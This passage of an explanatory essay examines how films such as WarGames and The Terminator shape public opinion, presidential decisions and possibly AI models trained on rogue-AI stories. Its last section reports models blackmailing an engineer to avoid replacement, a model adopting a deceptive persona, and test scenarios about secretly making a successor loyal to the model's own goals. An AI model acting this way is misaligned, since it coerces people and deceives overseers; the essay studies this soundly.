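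| Could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |

The last two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

The evidence in the first row is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear in only one in 200 surveys. The paper's own counts give about 0.19, or nearly one in five. The other gaps are too large to dismiss as chance, and they don't fit the idea that films frighten people about AI in general. People who trusted the films were more hopeful, and less likely to think AI could take jobs or spy on people. But Nader and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for age, gender or education. Young, educated men were more optimistic about AI in their survey, so the gaps may partly reflect who finds films realistic.

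Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, have stronger evidence because they questioned the same people twice. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, they asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether, then combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour). They could then test whether people who watched more science fiction in March had become more or less favourable by the autumn, controlling for total television viewing, politics, religion, education, income and other factors.

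Watching science fiction made no detectable difference on its own. Each step up the viewing scale went with a change of 0.02 points, well within the margin of error. Following technology news did make a difference, of 0.10 points a step, so people who followed it nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than people who rarely did.

Science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other habits. In the second version of Brewer and colleagues' model, the change that goes with one more step of viewing is:

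0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

*News* is how often a person follows technology news and *talk* is how often they discuss technology with people they know, both from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). Each step up in viewing goes with a rise of 0.20 for somebody who follows the news daily but rarely talks about technology, and a fall of 0.25 for somebody who talks about it daily but rarely follows the news. Brewer and colleagues had expected the first result, because news coverage was mostly favourable and might lead viewers to remember the helpful machines. Conversation may instead remind them of the frightening ones. The effect is small, since adding this combination and two others to the model explained less than 1% more of the variation in people's attitudes.

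These results may differ from Liang and Lee's because that study measured fear, while Brewer and colleagues measured support for developing the technology. Someone can want AI developed and still think it might cause a disaster, as several heads of AI companies do.

### Who chooses to watch

Even a strong link between viewing and opinion would not show that films shaped opinion, because people who already care about technology are more likely to choose science fiction. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts and that films have no effect on anybody. Of the enthusiasts, 60% watch a lot of science fiction, and 80% support AI regardless of how much they watch. Of the others, 20% watch a lot, and 50% support AI, again regardless of viewing. Support for AI would then be 72.5% among people who watch a lot of science fiction and 60% among everyone else.

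| | Heavy viewers | Light viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 300, of whom 240 support AI | 200, of whom 160 support AI |
| Others | 100, of whom 50 support AI | 400, of whom 200 support AI |
| Support for AI | **72.5%** | **60%** |

A survey would show a gap of 12.5 points, and researchers might conclude that science fiction makes people like AI. The same problem can hide a real effect. If the films frightened heavy viewers and lowered their support by 12.5 points, the survey would show no difference.

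Some of the favourable results may arise because people who already like the idea of intelligent machines choose to watch science fiction. Bingaman and Tellesen (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to support the use of AI in agriculture. Their existing tastes seem a much likelier explanation than the influence of any film. Brewer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing people with their own earlier answers, but their method only detects changes over six months. It would miss a lasting fear that a viewer had acquired from watching *The Terminator* as a child.

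*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Surveys therefore mostly compare people who have seen many of these films with people who have seen a few. If the first film causes most of the fear, or if people absorb the plots from jokes and advertisements, the two groups could be equally frightened and the surveys would not detect the films' effect.

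Countries with different films might make a better comparison. Curran and colleagues, whose work Pintér describes, examined newspaper coverage of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chinese papers presented the program as a threat less often than American ones did. The researchers thought one reason might be that China has no tradition of apocalyptic stories about AI. But Chinese and American newspapers differ in many other ways, including who controls them.

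Asking people what shaped their views of AI is unreliable because they may not know. Researchers can also misjudge the influence of fiction. In an Italian survey, Sartori and Bocca found that people born between 1997 and 2003 feared AI much more than older people did, and they partly blamed series such as *Black Mirror* and *Westworld*. But young Italians differ from their parents in many ways besides what they watch, and in Nader and colleagues' American survey, younger people were more optimistic about AI.

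### What happens in experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to watch because researchers decide at random who sees what. The best-known experiment on this subject, Young and Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018), studied opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. According to Pintér's summary, it used a representative 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and tested, among other things, whether the framing of the subject or a reminder of science fiction changed people's answers.

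Neither had a significant effect across the whole sample. Opinions depended much more on what people had watched before the study. Science fiction viewers were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had been thinking about science fiction just before answering. Viewers of frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

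The "yes" in the title therefore rests mainly on viewing habits, which were not randomly assigned, and the two audiences may differ in other ways. The result about reminders is better evidence of influence, because it suggests that regular viewers drew on the films in their answers once reminded of them. Still, opposition to autonomous weapons is a poor measure of fear of rogue AI. People might object because the weapons could kill the wrong people, or because nobody would be accountable, without expecting the weapons to rebel.

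Brewer and colleagues describe a second experiment, run by Bingaman and colleagues. Participants read a text that presented AI either as a tool of progress or as a Pandora's box, a danger that cannot be contained once released. With the text, they saw pictures of voice assistants, helpful robots or menacing film AIs, or no picture. The pictures alone did not change support for AI, but they reinforced a text that matched them. Support was highest among people who saw friendly machines with the hopeful text and lowest among those who saw film villains with the alarming one.

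The film villains had no effect without an alarming text beside them, so Pintér's conclusion that science fiction films could fundamentally influence whether the public accepts AI is too strong. However, a still picture is a very weak substitute for a film. Nobody becomes absorbed in it for two hours, so the experiment doesn't test narrative transportation.

Kumar and Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films, read an article about people and robots, and then answer questions. Nearly half thought a machine takeover was realistic. However, Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. There was also no comparison with students who had watched something else, so the films could have raised the figure, lowered it or had no effect on it.

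In a better test, researchers would show a film like *Ex Machina* to half of a large group and a thriller without any AI to the other half. A month later, they would ask both halves how likely they thought particular failures were, such as an AI system deceiving the people who test it. Pintér found few experiments that directly measure how science fiction affects attitudes, and a lack of long-term studies. He concludes that the effect is complex and depends on context, including the news people follow, the people they talk to, their generation and their country. That is fair, but with so few experiments, some of the apparent complexity may come from researchers asking different questions of different people.

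### News, expert warnings and personal use

Until a few years ago, news seems to have made people more favourable to AI, if it had any effect. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of the coverage they examined from 2020 presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both ideas when asked what AI brought to mind, but on balance they supported AI more. Choi, Lee and colleagues similarly found that, among 1,206 American adults, those who had received more information about AI from the media supported it more, particularly if they felt angry or not very hopeful about it. Information from other people made no significant difference.

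Both surveys came before news such as the attack on Hugging Face, and following the news closely might now have the opposite effect.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Cultivation works slowly, so it can't easily explain a rise of 14 points in eight months, especially as *The Terminator* had already been out for almost forty years. ChatGPT is a more likely cause. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, and extensive news coverage and public warnings from experts followed. The films may have affected how people understood that news.

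The polls can't separate the effect of expert warnings from that of other news. Neri and Cozman's study of social media suggests that a famous expert such as Stephen Hawking can spread concern. Films may have contributed too, since newspapers often illustrated such warnings with pictures of the Terminator, as Eden complained.

Using AI seems to make people rely less on films for their ideas about it, though it doesn't always make them less worried. In a 2020 University of Delaware survey, 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, a higher share than among people who did not use one. But as with science fiction, people who like the technology are more likely to choose it. In another study that Pintér covers, Bruckenberger and colleagues interviewed people as they met a real robot on the street. Many arrived with hopes and fears from films and adjusted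 them to what the robot could do.

### Imagining a disaster and expecting one

The most useful evidence on how films affect attitudes to AI comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which separates what people can imagine from what they expect. The researchers interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom was studying science or technology. They did half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

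In Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, students easily described bad futures, such as machine dictatorships and wars against robots. About a third of them sometimes just named a film, as in "Like the Matrix!", and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, and included better healthcare, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to draw on.

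The films had much less influence on what the students expected. Most thought the disasters were exaggerated, or placed them 100 to 200 years away. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six rejected it entirely. Students usually thought it greatly exaggerated a little truth. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative.

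Avoiding the films did little to keep students from being influenced by their plots. Three-quarters of the students said they didn't like science fiction, but 50 of the 60 mentioned it without a prompt. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them still mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This supports the suspicion that surveys comparing heavy and light viewers miss part of the effect.

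The second group of students relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Experience did not reassure everybody. Some students found the films more believable because a program could already hold a fluent conversation.

Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and the gap may have other causes. One student suggested that a bad future is easier to imagine because it offers more drama than one in which everyone is satisfied. If so, a preference for conflict could explain both the films and the students' answers. To show that the films cause the gap, researchers would have to give people hopeful stories and test whether they then imagined good futures better.

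Larger surveys fit the same pattern. When Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. Those who mentioned it were no less supportive of AI than anyone else. Only 56 of the 1,936 respondents mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. In British focus groups about earlier technologies, such as genetically modified crops, Hughes and Kitzinger found that people often used science fiction ironically, or as shorthand for a worry they already had. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for the public's fears lets them avoid responding to those fears.

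People also worry about AI futures without killer robots. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) presented a representative sample of the British public with four hopes and four fears about AI. The hopes were much longer life, freedom from work, the fulfilment of every desire, and power over others. The fears were losing one's identity, becoming useless, growing apart from other people, and a machine uprising. Only longer life and freedom from work excited people more than they worried them. The other two hopes caused more concern than excitement, though neither involves a machine uprising. The best-known stories were about automation, followed by AI becoming more powerful than people. Cave and colleagues did not test whether films had caused the worry.

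This evidence suggests that fiction influences which dangers people picture more than how much they worry. That could still do harm, because somebody who pictures a robot war two centuries from now may feel no urgency about a trading program or a software agent today. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot, a complaint safety researchers also make about the Terminator.

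Films can also prompt better discussion of AI. Before their survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. They described an AI that is "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and ruins the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory fails for much the same reason.

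## Films in the decisions of governments and in debates among researchers

A film can change government policy by influencing a single viewer, the president. Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a film at Camp David, the presidential country retreat, about a dangerous computer. Each later signed an order about computers, and journalists credited the film in both cases.

A film influenced a decision if, without it, officials would have decided something else, decided later or not decided at all. It isn't enough that the president saw the film and talked about it, because he might have signed the order anyway. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of issuing an order if its leader sees a certain film and a 60% chance if not. If the film never puts anyone off, then out of 100 such governments 80 issue the order, and 60 of those would have done so without the film. Once the order exists,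 the chance that the film made the difference is:

(0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 25%

If the order had only a 10% chance without the film, the answer would be 87.5%. Nobody can measure these chances for a single historical event, but the formula shows why what officials were already doing before the president watched the film matters so much.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The government's response to *WarGames* was almost entirely about how the boy got into the computer, although the danger in the film comes from a program that does not distinguish a game from a war.

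Reagan watched *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to the White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983). He saw it so early because Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Californian freeway, ringing her office the next day and arranging the screening.

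The following Wednesday, Reagan met members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed what happened from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), he writes that Reagan put down his index cards and described the plot in detail while some of his guests tried not to smile. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

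Reagan could have been asking whether a stranger could break into a military computer, or whether a computer could mistake a game for an attack. Kaplan thinks he meant the break-in, and Vessey's answer fits that reading. Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who used to work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he expected other countries to learn to do the same to American systems.

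The film's writers, Lasker and Walter Parkes, checked whether the break-in was plausible. The boy's computer dials every number in an area until another computer answers, and they doubted that the military would leave a computer connected to a public telephone line. They asked Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force. Ware, who had helped design the software for the real computer, told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends.

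Ware had warned about insecure networks in 1967, with little effect. In *Dark Territory*, Kaplan describes how the chief scientist of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superior not to impose a security requirement so early. He compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers. Latham, one of Reagan's officials, was an old friend of Ware's, so he had already heard from Ware the warning that Reagan took from the film.

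In September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984). It required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information and gave the director of the NSA power to set minimum standards for government computers as well as communications.

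### Would Reagan have signed it anyway?

Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the memos and studies that led to the directive. Other government papers make this less certain.

The CIA's files contain an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). In a covering note dated 7 September 1983, a CIA official explained that a National Security Council staff member had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. That timing is consistent with Kaplan's account, but also with a routine update of a six-year-old policy, and the note does not give the date of the decision to rewrite it.

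The film may have had more effect on the directive's scope. The 1977 policy covered communications, and the NSA's draft added computers, which the CIA official called a significant and controversial change. In notes from that winter, the CIA (1983) recorded that its deputy director had got computer security removed. In February 1984 the NSA produced a new draft with "all the things we were against in the earlier version", and the final directive covers computers. A president worried about young hackers would have helped the NSA in this dispute. However, the NSA also had its own reason to add computers, since it stood to gain a much larger role, and the film does not appear in these papers.

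The government had other reasons to act. In October 1984, The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Names Group To Stop Information Leaks* (1984) reported that Reagan had set up a Cabinet-level group after intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was eavesdropping to learn about the space shuttle. This was probably the steering group that NSDD-145 created. Congress was moving in the same direction. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee.

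WarGames did have some influence on Congress, though. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while they considered the first federal laws against hacking. But legislators would have had reason to worry about hacking even without the film. That same summer, the press discovered the 414s, a group of young people in Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

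*WarGames* very likely led Reagan to ask about computer security in June 1983, and it may have helped to keep computers in the directive. The evidence does not show that the policy depended on the film, and Reagan would probably have signed some replacement for the 1977 policy without it. In hindsight, the film stands out among the more than 300 that the Reagan Library lists him as watching while president, because it resembles a later policy.

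Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, soon objected that the directive gave a spy agency authority over civilian computers, and Congress passed a law that took away most of that authority. Two years after the directive, NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) came out under it, so the system the directive set up did operate for a while. MEL Magazine therefore goes too far in claiming that privacy concerns prevented the directive's main committee from ever forming.

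The published text of NSDD-145 does not mention the other half of the plot of *WarGames*, in which a program controls the missiles. Lasker says the film's message was to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that the general in charge of the real command centre loved it. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes the film led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and involve more people, but he gives no evidence. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched it with Reagan, says the president had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before. The film is therefore a good example of one that helped computer security, but not of one that changed how governments control their machines.

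### *Mission: Impossible* and the order of 2023

The Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, is a program built to sabotage enemy computers that has escaped. It makes a Russian submarine detect an enemy that isn't there, and the torpedo the submarine fires turns back and sinks it. It imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. Every major government wants to capture the Entity and use it, while Hunt wants to destroy it. An intelligence agency fills a room with typists to copy the agency's records on to paper, where the Entity can't alter them.

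*The Final Reckoning*, released in May 2025, adds a plan for nuclear war. The Entity takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one at a time and intends to wait out the destruction in a secure data vault. It has human followers, including some in the American government. Hunt's team traps it on a single storage device, so there is again a convenient way to stop the AI, as in the older films. The forged voice is much closer to real technology than the nuclear plot is.

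Biden watched the first of these films at Camp David in 2023 with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" beforehand, "he saw plenty more to worry about". On 30 October that year, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. The order also called for standards for testing models and guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

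Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, wrote in *Fortune* that the film had helped inspire Biden to sign. Reed's words don't support that. He was joking about a president who was already worried, and he listed other things that had impressed and alarmed Biden, such as fake images of himself and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Hagy and Jones themselves report that the order was months in the making, and the dates bear this out:

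| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its outline for an AI Bill of Rights |
| May 2023 | Heads of leading AI companies meet officials at the White House |
| 12 July 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in American cinemas |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, and says it is developing an executive order |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
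| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes it |

Even if Biden saw the film on its first night, only nine days passed before his staff were publicly committed to issuing an order. The chance of an order without the film was therefore close to 100%, so the film could have raised it very little.

The film could still have changed the order's wording. The passage that comes closest to describing the Entity is in the order's definition of the models it covers, which mentions models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". But Markus Anderljung and colleagues had used nearly the same phrase in a paper on regulating advanced AI, published on 6 July 2023, before the film opened. The drafters are much more likely to have taken the idea from researchers than from the film.

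Any influence the film had on Biden had little lasting effect on policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or undo anything that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

### Campaigners who want different stories

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it "the *WarGames* effect" when scientists help make a frightening film so that people will take a problem seriously. He told MEL Magazine that advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space hitting the Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around the subject.

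People who campaign about AI have often found that the best-known film, *The Terminator*, makes their subject easier to laugh at. Emilia Javorsky runs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation behind the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that the image suggests a scheming mind, whereas real systems have no malevolence. She was speaking from memory and had not counted the articles, but Eden had made a similar complaint about newspapers in 2016.

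The institute has responded by paying for other stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to describe a plausible and attractive future with very advanced AI. One entry imagined a central AI that shares out goods fairly, and another imagined digital nations without territory. The institute also supported Blue Sky, a scriptwriting contest, with Hollywood, Health & Society, a group that advises television writers. In the first winning script, a murder unsettles the residents of a town where AI serves everyone equally. Javorsky argues that people need to be able to imagine a good future in order to steer towards it.

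That is a reasonable answer to the "imagination gap" that Vicsek and Pinter found among students in Budapest, but a weaker answer to Javorsky's own complaint. Someone who thinks the danger is a robot with a grudge will not learn about badly chosen objectives from a story in which the AI works well.

Two frightening films backed by the Future of Life Institute come closer to the real risks. *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the institute made with Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones that recognise faces and kill selected people. Campaigners screened it for diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, where talks about autonomous weapons had started in 2014. *Artificial Escalation* (2023) shows military AI systems driving a crisis between the United States and China faster than officers can stop it. The machines in both films cause harm without hating anyone. The institute evidently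 doesn't mind frightening people about the right risks.

### Researchers who credit or blame science fiction

Some people in the field say fiction brought them into it. Bankston told MEL Magazine that he and many others do their jobs partly because of science fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has traced his commitment to a passage he read as a teenager in a collection by the novelist Vernor Vinge, one of whose characters he later caught himself citing as evidence. In the passage, Vinge explained why he found it so hard to write about minds greater than human ones, so Yudkowsky seems to have been persuaded more by an argument than by a plot.

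The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks saw *2001* as a boy in Australia. Although HAL commits murder in the film, Brooks found it inspiring because it was a machine that could interact with people. He went on to build robots and became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity.

Brooks and Yudkowsky both recall the influence of science fiction in their youth, but Brooks does not share Yudkowsky's belief that machines are dangerous. Their cases suggest that fiction can attract people to a subject without determining what they conclude about it, though the evidence is only two people's memories. By the counterfactual test, fiction may have influenced their choice of career more than their opinions.

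In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complained that people who discuss radical AI futures often adopt a "sci-fi" tone, which makes others take their claims less seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he criticised earlier warnings about AI for language that recalled religion or science fiction. But he opened that essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. This is a fair use of a film, because Amodei used the scene to introduce a question and then argued for his answer separately.

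### The films in the arguments of 2026

In July 2026, the film guide that ABC News carried quoted James Cameron's line "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen" as a recent remark. Cameron had said it three years earlier, in an interview in which he named the use of AI in weapons as the biggest danger.

It is hard to see how an official could have acted on *The Terminator* in 1984. Reagan could turn *WarGames* into a question that a general could answer within a week, because the script contained a checkable claim about telephone lines. *The Terminator* contained no such claim, and there was no system like Skynet to inspect.

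In September 2026, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, Nadworny, Detrow and Brumfiel discussed whether Hollywood had foreseen the danger in *Cineplexity*, a film feature on NPR. Scott Detrow, an NPR presenter, said "friends, we saw the movie", and that Cameron and Arnold Schwarzenegger had shown very clearly what happens when people give AI too much power. He was thinking partly of drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. But those drones are dangerous because people build them to kill, while Skynet in *The Terminator* turns on its own side, so the film combines two problems that need different solutions. Detrow added that he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos.

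The programme also played a clip of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. He argued that if there was even a tiny chance of AI going rogue, "it would have the capabilities to utterly dominate us". A sceptic could challenge either the probability or the capability. When the host asked Detrow for his reaction, he said the clip had made him think of *The Matrix*. Detrow was sympathetic to Coxon, but the conversation moved on to human batteries without anyone asking how large the chance was or how Coxon knew.

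Other people used the warnings' resemblance to science fiction to dismiss them. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained on the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world. He said the narrative was unhelpful to the public, the industry and governments, and that it discouraged the investment that would make AI safer.

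Huang has a financial interest, since his company sells most of the chips on which AI runs, but that doesn't make him wrong. Researchers could test his argument about investment by checking whether alarming publicity reduces or increases spending on safety. The label "science fiction" adds nothing to that argument, just as having seen the film adds nothing to Detrow's.

Brumfiel made better use of a film in the same discussion. He had just rewatched the end of *Ex Machina* and was struck that the audience never learns what Ava was thinking. He felt much the same when he read the strange messages that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had sent one another. He said that nobody knows how these systems work, which makes the outcome hard to predict. He used history rather than film to explain the pressure to build them anyway. The people who made the first nuclear weapons knew it was a bad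 idea, he said, but they were afraid that somebody else would make them.

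## Whether stories about rogue AI change the AI systems trained on them

Films may have influenced language models as well as people. Developers pretrain these models on internet text that repeats the plots of *2001* and *The Terminator* many times. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text how people expect an AI to behave. If they are right, stories about rogue AI have helped cause some of the behaviour they depict. The models that threatened an engineer in the blackmail tests of 2025, for example, may have been continuing a familiar plot.

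### From a plot to an action

The suspicion depends on four steps.

1. To predict how a story about HAL continues, a model in pretraining has to learn what characters like HAL do.
2. Later training teaches the model to play one particular character, a helpful assistant, mostly in ordinary conversations.
3. A prompt then puts the model into something that looks like a plot. The model is an AI at a company, a new system is about to replace it, and the engineer in charge has a secret.
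4. Later training contained nothing like this, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and continues the plot. If it has an email account, the next line of the story is a message it can send.

Any of this can happen without the model fearing replacement. The model may only be playing a role, as an actor plays a murderer without wanting to kill anyone, but when an agent uses its tools in that role, the effects are real.

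A simplified formula shows where developers could intervene. Suppose that the model can play only two characters, the assistant and a film AI, and that *w* is the chance that a prompt brings out the film AI:

P(blackmail) = w × P(blackmail | film AI) + (1 − w) × P(blackmail | assistant)

Suppose the film AI would blackmail the engineer 90% of the time and the assistant 1% of the time. If *w*, the weight on the film AI, is 0.001, as it might be for an ordinary office task, the overall chance of blackmail is about 1.1%. If a dramatic prompt raises *w* to 0.7, the chance is about 63%. Developers could lower *w* by training the assistant to stay in character in more kinds of situation. They could also lower the film AI's 90% rate by training the model on stories in which AIs behave better.

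In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who also led the work on the power-seeking theorem, publicised the idea that text predicting misaligned AI helps to produce it. Writing as TurnTrout (2025), he called this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives one of his reasons, which is that misbehaviour in real models often closely matches what bloggers and researchers had described beforehand. The models may have learned it from those descriptions, but the descriptions may also have been correct predictions, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for. Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

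Models can pick up a behaviour from a description. In one experiment that Transformer mentions, researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

While training Claude 4, a commercial model, Anthropic found that it sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because the training data included transcripts from that research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. This is good evidence for Turner's mechanism, although the source was research transcripts rather than a novel or a film.

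### Four training mixtures

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study. They trained four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and they trained each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first model got ordinary internet text, and the second got the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The third got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents describing AIs behaving badly, and the fourth got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents describing AIs behaving well.

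The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. The invented documents covered only the scenarios from articles, so the researchers could use the textbook scenarios to test whether a lesson carried over to new situations.

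The last column of the table shows the results after all four models received the same further training, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
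| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios and lasted through further training. Removing discussion of AI also helped, but much less.

The results for the bad documents don't fit the hypothesis well. They raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points on the article scenarios and made no difference on the textbook ones. Choosing at random between two options would give a rate of 50%, so 51% does not show that the model favoured bad actions. After further training, this model behaved better than the one previously trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that many bad examples early in training may make bad behaviour easier to train away later, in which case stories about rogue AI might even be useful.

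Timing seems to matter, however. When the researchers added the bad documents only in the last 1% of training, the rate of bad choices rose to about 74% on the article scenarios and 68% on the textbook ones. Further training lowered the first figure to 43%, still above the 34% for ordinary text. This is the study's strongest evidence that text about misaligned AI can do lasting harm. But a developer would have to add such documents late and in bulk to produce this effect, whereas old film plots are scattered throughout the training text.

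An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that the benefits of further training wore off. When the researchers then trained the models on harmless material, the models drifted back towards their previous behaviour.

The study has other limits. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train only one model for each mixture, so they could not measure how much results would vary between training runs. Picking one of two answers is also very different from writing a blackmail email. Their further training left out methods that leading companies use. Only a small part of it concerned safety, and that part dealt mainly with dangerous or offensive requests, so it may have done little to correct deception or power-seeking. Two publicly available models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, made bad choices in only 8% and 13% of the article scenarios under the same prompt. Their developers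 used different data and far more of it, but the scores suggest that a model can do well on this test without millions of specially written documents.

### How much of this was fiction?

The invented documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science-fiction passages and summaries of film plots, so the study doesn't show how much the fiction contributed. The filter was even less specific, because it looked for discussion of AI in general as well as villains such as HAL, and it flagged 9.3% of the main training text. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore measures the effect of removing news reports and technical papers along with stories. A model trained on very little text about AIs deceiving their makers may also fail to identify what would make the bad option attractive.

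Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only hopeful stories. They added 5,219 stories adapted from out-of-copyright fiction to include a helpful AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous character identified by a special label instead of "AI". Both sets worked much worse than the targeted documents, and the researchers describe the results as negative. One possible reason is that the targeted documents closely resembled the test, while most of the text in the stories was scenery and plot.

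Researchers could isolate the effect of rogue-AI fiction by removing only that fiction from one model's training text and only the non-fiction about rogue AI from another's. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so a university could afford the experiment. But models of that size are not capable enough for the blackmail test, and training a larger one would cost far more.

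### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

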